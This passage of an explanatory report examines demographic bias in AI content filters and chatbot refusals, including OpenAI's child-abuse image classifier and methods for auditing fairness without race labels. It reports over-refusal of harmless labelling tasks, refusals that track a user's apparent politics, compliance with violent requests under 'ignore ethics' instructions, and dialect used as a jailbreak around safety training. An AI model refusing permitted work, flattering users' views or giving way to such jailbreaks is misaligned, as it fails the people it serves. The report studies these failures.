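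These tests ended in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its newer moderation model, and the other companies may have changed their services since. Customers can cheaply repeat a swap test before choosing a filter.

### Requests about men and women

Researchers can also test a chatbot's refusals by swapping the group named in a request. In January 2025, Balestri gave Google's Gemini 2.0 four provocative requests, three sexual and one violent, each in a version about a man and one about a woman (*Gender and content bias in Large Language Models*, 2025). Each version ran 30 times, with instructions to comply and ignore ethics. The table compares Gemini's acceptance rates with those of ChatGPT-4o, which received the same requests in June 2024.

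| Request | ChatGPT-4o, man | ChatGPT-4o, woman | Gemini 2.0, man | Gemini 2.0, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, first | 86.7% | 6.7% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Sexual, second | 33.3% | 20.0% | 93.3% | 23.3% |
| Sexual, third | 23.3% | 0% | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| Violent | 80.0% | 0% | 93.3% | 46.7% |

On average, Gemini accepted 68% of the requests about men and 33% of those about women, while ChatGPT-4o had accepted 56% and 7%. Gemini therefore accepted requests about men about twice as often as those about women, compared with about eight times as often for ChatGPT-4o, but the gap in percentage points fell only from 49 to 35.

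Whether the change helped women depends on the request. For consensual sexual acts, the refusals had implied that women's bodies were more forbidden than men's. For violence, the refusals had protected women, and Gemini narrowed the gap by agreeing more often to explain how to attack a woman. Balestri doubts that this is progress. A company could also have closed that gap by refusing to explain how to attack a man.

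The study ran each request 30 times, which shows how consistently a model treats that wording. But it tested only four pairs of wordings, and the gap ranged from 3 points to 70, so other requests could easily have produced a different average.

### African American English

In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues examined collections of tweets that researchers used to train hate speech filters. The more a tweet looked like African American English, the more likely it was to carry a label such as "offensive". A filter trained on one of these collections wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in that dialect, compared with 9% of those in the English that white users typically wrote.

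Much of the problem was that people had mislabelled tweets in African American English, and the filter learned to reproduce those labels. Words that are rude in one community can be friendly in another, and the labellers didn't know who had written a tweet or to whom. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them it was probably in African American English.

The researchers measured false alarm rates in their own models, using labels that may have been unfair to the dialect, so the true gap could have been larger. The results are also old. Among the false alarms that Hartmann and colleagues read in 2024, dialect accounted for only 1% to 7% of the recorded reasons, depending on the service. That share depends on how many posts in dialect the test collections contained, so it doesn't show that the problem had gone. Testing for the problem would require comparing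 how often a service flags harmless posts in the two dialects.

The nearest recent evidence concerns reward models, which score possible replies during a chatbot's training so that it learns which ones people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) gave reward models matching texts in African American Language and in mainstream white English. The models' scores matched human preferences about 4% less often for the African American texts, and they often ranked those texts lower. A chatbot trained on these scores could learn to avoid the dialect, but the study didn't measure how often filters block users who write in it.

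In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on race, gender, religion and politics. Sometimes the instruction was in standard English, and sometimes it began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The model refused far less often when the instruction was in dialect, so they describe dialect as a "jailbreak", meaning a way around a model's safety training. This seems at first to be the reverse of Sap's result.

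In their comparison, the standard English prompts with many refusals also told the model who the user was, for example a Black or white sales executive, while the dialect prompts did not. A fairer comparison is with the standard English prompts that had no introduction either. Gemma evaded the task 95 times with those prompts and 116 times with African American English, a difference that could be chance. It evaded the task only 16 times when the instruction was in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The researchers used only one short instruction per dialect, drafted with a language model's help, so these results are weak evidence of how people who speak these dialects fare.

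### Whose ratings train the filters

Sap's result suggests that a filter inherits the standards of the people who label its training data. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) measured how much those standards differ, using answers from 16,221 people in the United States who had rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and said whether each should be removed. It compared ratings of the same comment to separate the rater's standards from the comment's content.

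Women wanted to remove 33% of the comments and men 30%. Asian raters wanted to remove 39%, Black raters 35% and Hispanic raters 33%, all more than white raters did. Lesbian, gay and bisexual raters wanted to remove 33%, and other raters 31%.

These differences look small, but they can change which comments survive. Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from the raters. For each comment, one randomly chosen member of the team who had rated it decided whether it stayed. They then calculated how much less toxic the remaining comments were in the eyes of each group:

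reduction = (average toxicity before − average toxicity after) ÷ average toxicity before

As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got less protection than others until they made up more than about 40% of the team. When the team mirrored the US population, lesbian, gay, bisexual and Black users benefited least. A filter trained on the majority's labels could repeat this pattern, because small groups are outvoted even when the raters are representative.

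The simulation used the opinions of paid online workers instead of a platform's rules, and an unusually high share of the comments were disputed. It is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of raters matters than of what results any company would get.

If more of the raters knew African American English, they would probably label fewer harmless posts in that dialect as offensive. But the Black raters in this sample wanted to remove more comments overall than the white raters did. Changing who labels the data could therefore lead the filter to wrongly block fewer posts in the dialect while blocking more posts in total.

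### Users who say who they are

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) studied how changing only a user's introduction affects the response to the same request. Simulated users gave a short biography to GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and asked for something it sometimes refused, such as an explanation of how people cheat on tests. One user introduced herself as Sarah, a Minnesota Vikings fan from the Midwest. The differences were clearest when users asked the model to argue for a political position.

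| Position requested | Refusals, conservative user | Refusals, liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal | 68% | 40% |

The model was more willing to argue for what the user already seemed to believe. It also appeared to guess politics from other information. To measure this, Li and colleagues compared the pattern of refusals for each user with the patterns for openly political users:

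apparent conservatism = correlation with refusals for conservatives − correlation with refusals for liberals

By this measure, GPT-3.5 treated men as more conservative than women, older people as more conservative than younger ones, and white users as more conservative than Black users. Among the Latino users, it treated the Cuban American as by far the most conservative, which matches how Cuban Americans tend to vote. It also treated football fans differently depending on their team, and treated Dallas Cowboys fans much like declared conservatives.

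For requests about dangerous or illegal information, the model refused women more than men and Asian Americans more than other groups. This evidence is weaker because refusals of these requests also differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same race. Each group consisted of only five biographies, which GPT-3.5 itself had written and which differed in more than race or gender, so a gap between two races could come from the particular people the model had invented. The political requests showed no such difference between sets.

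Later tests found that refusal rates depend heavily on the model. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models how various people, such as "a Black person" or "a Muslim person", would label a text. The task was harmless, so every refusal was a mistake. When asked how offensive a text was, Meta's Llama 2 refused up to 87% of the time, while its much newer Llama 3.2 refused no more than 2% of the time. Refusals also fell in Alibaba's newer models but rose in Google's, from 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma to 13% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

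Across all models and tasks, the average refusal rate was 14.7% for prompts that mentioned a Black person, 12.3% for a white person and 4.3% for a man. The high rate for white people suggests that the models reacted to any mention of race, not only to mentions of minorities. The prompts also mentioned these people as third parties. A model that refuses to guess what a Black person would find offensive may be trying to avoid a stereotype, and it might still answer a Black user's own question.

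In Haq and Saldías's experiment, users stated their identity when they introduced themselves. Gemma 3 failed to complete the task 7.5 percentage points more often for a Black sales executive than for a white one. Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety filters, but only 38 of the experiment's 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and the white executive received more of these than any other user. Almost all the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Any introduction made evasions more common, so the sentence openings used as prompts may have looked incomplete when they followed one. The Black executive still got worse service, but there is little evidence that a safety rule was the reason.

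*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, covers ten models and 2,700 user profiles, though it measured the models' political opinions more than their refusals. The models' opinions still shifted towards the user's when the profile stated a political ideology, but race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. Newer models are therefore still sensitive to stated politics, as Li and colleagues found with GPT-3.5, while evidence that chatbots refuse people because of their race or gender remains limited.

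## When a filter misses abuse of one group more than another

A safety filter can also fail people by missing abuse of them. In OpenAI's test of its newest CSAM classifier, the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If real uploads resemble the test images, the classifier protects Black children less well than others. One possible remedy is to use a lower threshold for pictures of the group whose abuse the filter misses more often. The filter would then have to guess people's race, and it would wrongly flag more harmless pictures of that group.

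### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI announced the classifier on November 16, 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, and published the model card the same day. Organisations that OpenAI approves can use the classifier for free. It looks for abuse images that no one has identified yet. OpenAI's general moderation model can't do this because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that collects reports of such material, gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing.

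Out of 1,000 abuse images from each group, the main signal would miss about 387 of those tagged as Black and between 97 and 155 of those from any other group, so it misses Black-tagged images two and a half to four times as often.

An overall figure would have hidden this. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives one such figure, OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abuse images. That is a large gain in precision, but it doesn't show whether the new classifier finds as many images of Black children as the existing tool does.

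The percentages don't show how many Black-tagged images were in the test, but chance is an unlikely explanation even if there were few. With 31 images, for example, a recall of 61.3% would mean the classifier caught 19, and the true rate would probably lie between 44% and 76%, still below the lowest rate for the other groups. This calculation assumes the images are unrelated, but pictures from one case may share a room, a camera and a child. A classifier that misses one is then likely to miss the others, so a few difficult cases could produce a large gap. Errors in the race tags could also distort the gap.

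The gap matters most for new images, because comparison with known material can still catch images that have already been identified, whoever is in them. Tech Policy Press describes new images as the most likely to show a child who is still being harmed. The same article reports fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, so a weakness in one can affect many platforms. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps in other classifiers, but without figures from the makers, outsiders can't tell whether those classifiers are better or worse than OpenAI's.

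A company might hesitate to disclose such a gap because offenders could exploit it. Tech Policy Press argues that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that a platform aware of the gap can send the affected images to human reviewers.

OpenAI's card also shows weaker results for images of the youngest children, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch. This is worrying because these children may need detection most. INTERPOL's *Study finds boys and very young children at greater risk* summarises a 2018 analysis, done with the child-protection network ECPAT, that linked very young victims to more severe abuse.

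### Possible causes

The training data may contain too few images of Black children. Data from past cases reflect the abuse that people have discovered and reported, and their coverage can be very uneven. In 2018, fewer than half of the world's countries were connected to INTERPOL's image database, and no African country was (Medical Xpress, 2018). OpenAI instead used NCMEC's data, which may have different gaps. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British database of abuse images, to perform differently.

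Legal limits on access make such problems hard to investigate. Gutfeter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, used data from a Polish hotline. One category had fewer than 50 images and another about 250, and the ages and sexes of the people shown were unevenly represented. The researchers couldn't look at the images. They ran their models on an isolated server and analysed only the combined results. A developer in that position can't look through the missed images to see what they have in common.

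But a shortage of training images doesn't always lead to worse results. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019) found that darker skin was underrepresented in two public collections of skin-disease photographs, but that a model's accuracy showed no trend from lighter to darker skin. The study used software to estimate skin tone and called for tests on more varied collections, so it casts some doubt on the link between scarce images and worse results but doesn't disprove it.

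Poor image quality could also contribute. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) tested face-detection software on degraded pictures and found error rates of 9.7% for people with darker skin and 8.5% for people with lighter skin. Among men aged 19 to 45, the software made 27 errors on darker-skinned faces for every 20 on lighter-skinned ones. The overall difference of 1.2 percentage points is far smaller than the gap of more than 20 points in OpenAI's test.

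Some classifiers may give lower scores to pictures of darker skin, whatever the pictures show. This would be consistent with Leu and colleagues' audit, in which nudity filters raised fewer false alarms for darker-skinned people. But OpenAI's race tags are only a rough guide to skin tone because, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, US racial categories don't measure physical traits.

The classifier may also mistake some Black children for adults, as people do. Adultification bias is the tendency to see Black girls as older, more sexual and less innocent than white girls of the same age. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Jane Castleman and Aleksandra Korolova asked four image generators for pictures of girls of different races and ages, and had people judge the results. With Meta's generator and Playground, the Black girls looked older and wore more revealing clothes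 than the white girls. Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no similar bias.

Castleman and Korolova also asked language models to rate girls of different races from 1 to 5 on traits such as "mature" and "does not need protection". On average, the models rated Black girls 0.62 points higher than white girls on these traits, but also 0.43 points higher on unrelated traits such as "kind". So only about 0.19 points of the difference is specific to adultification. GPT-4o, however, rated Black girls lower than white girls on the adultification traits.

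These experiments tested what models draw and write, so they don't show that a classifier overestimates the age of Black girls in photographs. The results for Cognitec's algorithm are closer evidence because they come from photographs of real people. The algorithm classified more than half of the 16-year-olds born in West Africa as adults. Such errors matter most in systems that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. If the estimator puts a 15-year-old's age at 19, the system classifies the picture as adult nudity. A classifier trained on confirmed abuse images, like OpenAI's, can use other signs, but it may still have learned to rely on apparent age.

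The people who label the data can make the same mistake. The analysis by INTERPOL and ECPAT found that victims' ages are hard to determine accurately, particularly across ethnic groups. If labellers mistook some Black teenagers for adults, those images would be missing from both the training data and the test, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

OpenAI could narrow down the cause by splitting its results further by age and image quality. If overestimated ages cause the gap, it should be widest for teenagers and almost disappear for toddlers. If image quality causes it, the gap should shrink among sharp, well-lit pictures. A gap that remained in both comparisons would point to the training data.

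### Why a filter can't be equally accurate in every way

Even if OpenAI closed the gap in recall, its classifier could be less accurate for some groups by another measure. The table shows an invented filter with the same recall and false positive rate for two groups. Each group has 10,000 uploads, but abuse images make up 2% of group A's uploads and 1% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
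| Abuse images | 200 | 100 |
| Abuse images flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Harmless images | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| Harmless images flagged | 98 | 99 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 65% | 48% |

A flag is right about two times in three for group A and less than half the time for group B. The reason is that precision depends on how common abuse images are:

correct flags ÷ wrong flags = (recall ÷ false positive rate) × (abuse images ÷ harmless images)

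When both groups have the same recall and false positive rate, the first part of the product is also the same. The second part is twice as large for group A, so flags on group A's content are more reliable.

Making precision equal would make one of the other measures unequal. To reach 65% precision in group B while still catching 90 abuse images, the filter could raise only 49 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 0.5% instead of 1%. If the false positive rate stayed at 1%, precision in group B would be only 50% even if the filter caught all 100 abuse images.

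All three measures can match only if abuse images are equally common in both groups, or in special cases such as a filter that never raises a false alarm. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict in 2017 for software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

A child shown in an abuse image depends on high recall, while a parent who uploads a holiday photograph depends on a low false positive rate. A police officer deciding how seriously to take a flag needs to know the precision. The conflict between these measures doesn't excuse the gap in OpenAI's test, because recall doesn't mathematically have to differ between groups. A developer could aim for equal recall and equal false positive rates and accept that precision will vary.

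### The argument for separate thresholds

Someone who puts recall first might argue that equal protection requires a filter to know which group a person belongs to. The argument has four premises:

1. With one threshold for everyone, the filter catches a smaller share of the abuse of some groups.
2. Better training won't close this gap.
3. The filter can tell which group the people in a picture belong to.
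4. Catching an equal share of abuse in every group is worth the extra false alarms.

If a filter misses more abuse of some groups than of others, it would follow that it should guess the group and use a lower threshold for the groups it underprotects, if the law allows both.

OpenAI's results support the premise about a single threshold, at least for the images and threshold it tested. But the size of the gap can change with the threshold. Recall can't exceed 100%, so if OpenAI kept lowering the threshold for everyone, recall for Black-tagged images would eventually catch up with recall for the other groups. OpenAI wouldn't have to guess anyone's race to do this, but the filter would raise more false alarms for everyone.

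Better training is much less certain to fail. Microsoft nearly eliminated its gender classifier's errors on darker-skinned women within about a year. But abuse images are harder to obtain than portraits, and OpenAI depends on other organisations for them. Its remedy for its text filter was to train it on artificial sentences about different groups, but it can't do the same with images because artificial abuse images are also illegal in many countries. Training on harmless pictures of Black children could still help if the classifier has trouble recognising that a person is a child.

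Retraining takes time, however, and the existing filter will keep missing some children's pictures until the new model is ready. Separate thresholds therefore make more sense as a stopgap than as a permanent solution. A developer that retrains its classifier also needs race tags, but only to check whether the gap has closed. Tech Policy Press suggests that NCMEC or a similar organisation keep a secure collection of test images for these checks. Developers would submit their models and receive results for each group without handling the images.

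The filter may also be unable to recognise a person's group reliably. FairFace got race wrong for about a tenth of clear studio portraits, and abuse images may be dark or blurred, or show no face. The following example uses invented numbers to show the effect of wrong guesses. Suppose a tenth of all pictures show the affected group, and a race classifier recognises 80% of these but wrongly assigns 5% of the others to the group. Lowering the threshold raises recall from 61% to 87% for the affected group and from 87% to 95% for everyone else, but also raises the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. The false alarms in the table are for 10,000 harmless pictures.

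| Threshold | Recall, affected group | Recall, everyone else | False alarms, affected group (1,000 pictures) | False alarms, everyone else (9,000 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for everyone | 61% | 87% | 10 | 90 |
| Lower where the classifier detects the affected group | 82% | 87% | 26 | 99 |
| Lower for everyone | 87% | 95% | 30 | 270 |

Because some guesses about people's group are wrong, a fifth of the affected group's pictures still get the standard threshold, so recall rises to 82% instead of 87%. More than a third of the harmless pictures judged by the lower threshold show people from other groups. Even so, separate thresholds close most of the gap with 125 false alarms, while lowering the threshold for everyone causes 300.

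The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the abuse classifier and the race classifier are likely to fail on the same pictures. A blurred image without a visible face, for example, is hard for both. The filter would often apply the standard threshold to such an image, even though it needs the lower one.

The premise about false alarms is partly a question of values. In the example, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 2.6% for the affected group and from 1% to 1.1% for everyone else. Parents often upload pictures of their own children, so if the affected group is Black, Black families would bear most of the extra false alarms. The filter would protect their children better, but the parents' risk of being falsely accused would be more than twice that of other parents.

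Being flagged for abuse material can have serious consequences. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* on a San Francisco father who had photographed his sick toddler for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account. OpenAI now pauses a ChatGPT user's access for 24 hours after flagging an attempt to find abuse material. Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities, according to Newsroom America.

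A company can have people review flagged pictures before it accuses anyone. OpenAI approves an organisation only if it has a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, as ROOST explains. A company could use the lower threshold only to send more pictures to its reviewers. At fal, a company that hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images. Flags with lower scores would probably be wrong more often, and each time a stranger would see a family's private photograph. Review also can't correct a mistake that the reviewer shares. A reviewer who takes a Black 15-year-old for an adult will dismiss a correct flag, whatever the threshold.

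## Measuring unequal blocking when race and gender are not recorded

Companies rarely record their users' race and often don't know their gender, so they can't count how often a filter blocks each group. An auditor has to ask people their race or gender, hire annotators to label it, infer it, or compare matched test cases. Random mistakes in the labels make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. But the gap can look too large if the labels and the filter depend on the same cue, such as a feminine-looking face. Meta has described in detail how it estimates race across its US users, but the race figures it has published concern housing advertisements, not blocked content.

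### Four ways to get the missing labels

| Method | Cost | Main source of error | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people | High, especially for small groups | People who answer may differ from those who don't | People choose to answer, but someone must protect the answers |
| Hire annotators | Rises with every picture | Annotators can only judge appearance | Strangers see users' pictures |
| Use matched test cases | Low | The test cases may not resemble real use | Needs no user data |
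| Infer the attribute | Low for each person | Guesses are worse for some groups than others | Creates sensitive estimates about people who never agreed to them |

Only a survey can show how people identify themselves, but it needs many respondents. A sample of 1,500 pictures from a group is enough to tell a false positive rate of 5% from one of 3%. If the group makes up 5% of users and each respondent contributes one picture, a random survey needs about 30,000 respondents to collect that many.

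Annotators can save work by labelling samples of the blocked pictures and of all the pictures. The auditor then calculates:

women's blocking rate = (blocked pictures × women's share of them) ÷ (all pictures × women's share of them)

Suppose a filter blocks 800 of 10,000 harmless pictures, and the samples suggest that women appear in 75% of the blocked pictures and 50% of all pictures. That would mean the filter blocks 600 of 5,000 pictures of women (12%) and 200 of 5,000 pictures of men (4%). *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) develops a related approach called quantification, which estimates how many members of a group are in a set without needing to label each one correctly.

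Matched tests, such as Hartmann and colleagues' sentence pairs, show what makes a filter react but not how many users it affects, because a filter may react strongly to a word that hardly anyone types.

Inference can cover every account, but an estimate of race from a surname and address describes the account holder, who may not be the person in the picture. Such estimates can help show whether a filter blocks more uploads by Black users, but not whether it blocks more pictures of Black people.

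### How wrong labels shrink the gap

Suppose a filter blocks 12% of harmless pictures of women and 4% of those of men, a gap of 8 percentage points. The auditor guesses each person's gender from the name on the account, and everyone has uploaded a picture of themselves. Women make up 90% of the people labelled as women and 10% of those labelled as men. The blocking rates the auditor sees are mixtures:

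- labelled as women: 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 4% = 11.2%
- labelled as men: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.8%

The measured gap is 6.4 points. To get the general rule, write p for the share of women among people labelled as women and q for their share among people labelled as men. The two rates are then:

- labelled as women: p × women's rate + (1 − p) × men's rate
- labelled as men: q × women's rate + (1 − q) × men's rate

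Subtracting the second from the first gives:

measured gap = true gap × (p − q)

An auditor who knows p and q can recover the true gap by division, which here gives 6.4 ÷ 0.8 = 8. The auditor could get both shares by asking a sample of the labelled people for their gender.

The measured gap shrinks more when the group is small. Suppose a race classifier recognises 80% of a group's members and wrongly assigns 5% of other people to it. If the group makes up half of 1,000 people, the classifier labels 400 members correctly and adds 25 others, so p is 94% and q is 17%. If the group makes up a tenth, the classifier labels 80 members correctly and adds 45 others, so p falls to 64% and q to 2%. A true gap of 8 points would appear as 6.1 points in the first case and 4.9 in the second, although the classifier's error rates are the same in both. A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance,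 so the auditor would need roughly 2.6 times as many pictures to detect a 4.9-point gap as an 8-point one.

The rule assumes that, within each gender, the filter blocks mislabelled people at the same rate as correctly labelled people. That is plausible when the labels come from names and the filter checks only pictures. A man called Andrea may get the wrong label, but his name doesn't affect whether the filter blocks his photograph.

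### When the label and the filter share a cue

The assumption fails if the auditor uses a face classifier and the filter also reacts to faces. Suppose the classifier labels the faces of 900 out of 1,000 women and 100 out of 1,000 men as feminine, and the filter blocks 12% of pictures with those faces and 4% of the others, whatever the person's gender.

The classifier labels everyone with a feminine-looking face as a woman, so the auditor measures a gap of 8 points. But the filter blocks 11.2% of the women and 4.8% of the men, so the true gap is 6.4 points. Dividing by 0.8, the right correction for labels based on names, would raise the estimate to 10 points, even further from the true gap.

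The 8-point figure correctly measures how the filter treats people who look feminine, but it is wrong as an estimate of the gap between women and men. An auditor should therefore decide which gap to measure before trying to correct the figure.

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain the same problem with an imaginary lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. One racial group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and the other group makes up the rest. If the neighbourhoods are the same size, the lender approves 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone their neighbourhood's majority race would measure a gap of 100 points.

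Their remedy is to count each person partly in both groups:

group's approval rate = sum of membership probabilities for approved people ⁄ sum of membership probabilities for everyone

Each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in the first group and 0.3 in the second. With these weights, the estimated rates equal the true rates of 70% and 30%. The method is accurate when the outcome doesn't depend on race among people who share the clue used to guess their race, which here is the neighbourhood.

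Weighting can make the estimate worse if that condition fails. The table applies both corrections to the two invented filters.

| What the filter reacts to | True gap | Measured gap | After dividing by 0.8 | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, regardless of the cue used for the label | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| A feminine-looking face | 6.4 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 6.4 |

To choose between division and weighting, an auditor could ask a sample of people for their gender and check how often the filter blocks those the classifier mislabelled. Division is appropriate if the filter blocks men labelled as women as rarely as other men, and weighting is appropriate if it blocks them as often as correctly labelled women. Real filters may fall between these two cases. Leu and colleagues' heat maps suggest that nudity filters react to women's faces, so an audit that relies on a face classifier should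 include this check.

Chen and colleagues also tested their method on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicants' race. They hid the recorded race and estimated it from the racial mix of each applicant's census tract, a small area used for population counts. Giving each person a single label overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Raising the probability needed for a label from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

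The true gaps lay between the two estimates, but an auditor can't assume they always will. In another of Chen and colleagues' invented examples, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, and both estimates are too high. The true gap is 10 points, but single labels give 46 and weighting gives about 18.

### Tests that allow for labelling errors

A different approach is to ask whether a gap survives extra labelling errors. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, designed such a test to check whether men and women in a collection of face pictures have the same mix of ages and skin types. Their test works roughly as follows:

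1. Check the classifier's labels against hand-labelled pictures to find its error rates.
2. Randomly swap a matching share of the labels between "man" and "woman", and replace some of the age or skin labels with hand-made ones.
3. Test for a difference, repeat the process many times, and use the median result.

Three annotators labelled 10,000 generated faces and 1,500 photographs of celebrities to check the method. An ordinary audit would need only 100 to 1,000 hand-labelled pictures. Allowing for the classifier's errors matters because it identified skin type correctly in 76% of the generated faces and at most 65% of the celebrity photographs.

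The correction changed 88 of 126 results, and in 84 of those cases it made the test more lenient. Lafargue and colleagues accept this because they don't want false alarms to discourage people from using the test. In a filter audit, a finding of "no difference" would therefore be weak evidence that the filter treats groups alike. The random swaps also shrink a gap the same way weighting does. If the original errors had already hidden part of the gap, the swaps would hide more of it.

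In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked three image generators for pictures of people with particular surnames, jobs or home towns, whose expected racial mix they could look up in US census figures. They used 50 prompts of each kind and generated 100 pictures per prompt, then compared the apparent race of the people pictured with the census figures. All three generators showed Black people less often than those figures implied.

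The method still needs race labels for the pictures, and the study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini's agreement with two human labellers averaged 0.715, compared with 0.786 between the humans. Gemini was more likely than the humans to label a person Hispanic, often someone they considered white. The study doesn't correct for these errors, so its finding that Google's Imagen 4 Fast drew too many Hispanic people for place prompts may partly reflect Gemini's mislabelling.

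An audit of blocking could use the same prompts without labelling any pictures. It would compare how often the filter blocks "a person with the last name Charles" with how often it blocks the same prompt using names that are less common among Black Americans. This would measure how the name and the resulting pictures affect blocking, but not whether Black users have more requests blocked.

### How Meta estimated its users' race

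In November 2021, Roy Austin, who led Meta's civil rights team, announced in *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (Austin, 2021) that the company would study whether people of different races had different experiences on its platforms in the United States. Meta planned to estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes and to supplement those estimates with a voluntary survey.

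Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) explains how the Instagram survey kept each person's answer from the company. The polling firm YouGov received the answers under random identification numbers, without account names. Meta knew which account belonged to each number but never received the answers.

YouGov split every answer into encrypted pieces and distributed them among outside institutions, including three universities. As a simplified example, if 1 means that a person is Black, the pieces might be 57, −81 and 25, which add up to 1. No single piece reveals the answer. To compare groups, Meta uploaded an encrypted value for each respondent, such as a classifier's score. The institutions jointly added up the values for one racial group and returned only the total, with some random noise. For a filter audit, the value could be 1 for every user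 with a wrongly blocked post and 0 for everyone else, so the total would be the number of affected users in that group, give or take the noise.

Meta doesn't appear to have published results from this survey, or figures by race for its moderation filters. Its published race figures come from a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, which had accused Meta of discrimination in its housing advertising system. Under the settlement, Meta had to make the people who saw a housing ad resemble the people eligible to see it. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) says the software making these adjustments receives only noisy totals by estimated race, not an estimate for each person.

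The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results. It measured the difference between the two audiences as

difference = ½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) reports that the difference by estimated race was at most 5% for 57.6% of housing ads shown at least 300 times between May and August 2023, above the target of 52.6%. The difference by sex, which users had reported themselves, was at most 5% for 86.7% of the ads.

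The race figure depends on Meta's decision to assign a person to a racial group if the estimated probability was above 50%. Because Meta had no individual records from the period to share, Guidehouse tested this cut-off on a million invented users and 1,000 invented ads. Without privacy noise, 39.2% of the ads met the 5% standard with the 50% cut-off and 48.5% met it with a 60% cut-off, although the ads and their audiences were the same. Guidehouse still considered 50% reasonable because it is common practice.

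Privacy noise had a smaller effect overall, reducing the share from 39.2% to 36.6%, but it could matter for a single ad. In 30 runs on the same data, one ad's measured difference ranged from 7.35% to 9.38%. Noise would be a bigger problem in a filter audit, where the counts may be small. If a filter wrongly blocked 12 people in a group of 100, noise of plus or minus 5 could change the measured rate to 17% or 7%. In a group of 10,000, the same noise would change it by only 0.05 percentage points.

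The Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms* lists five Guidehouse reports, the last updated in December 2024. Axios (2025) reported that Austin left Meta in January 2025. Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026.

LinkedIn has since developed a similar system for its US members. It combines estimates based on surname and address with a small survey in which members report their own race or ethnicity, and it protects both with encryption and added noise (Osoba, 2026). Such a survey could also show how often the estimates are wrong, and whether a filter treats mislabelled people differently from other members of their group.

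## What the law allows

EU law bans software that infers people's race from their faces or bodies, with exceptions for labelling collections of images and for some police work. A filter that lowers its threshold when it detects a Black child is therefore probably illegal in the EU, while race tags in a test set are legal under strict conditions. EU law is far more lenient about age and gender. The United States has no comparable federal ban, and a group of Black and Hispanic video makers who accused YouTube's software of racial bias lost their case in 2023. Most of the privacy and AI rules protect only real people, so they hardly affect filters that classify invented faces.

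### Real people and invented faces

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable living people. If a user uploads a beach photograph of his nephew and a filter estimates that the boy is under 18, that estimate is personal data about the boy. The same estimate about an AI-generated swimmer isn't about a real person, but a note on the user's account that he requested the image is personal data about him. A generated picture can also count as personal data if the prompt names a real person or the generator worked from their photograph.

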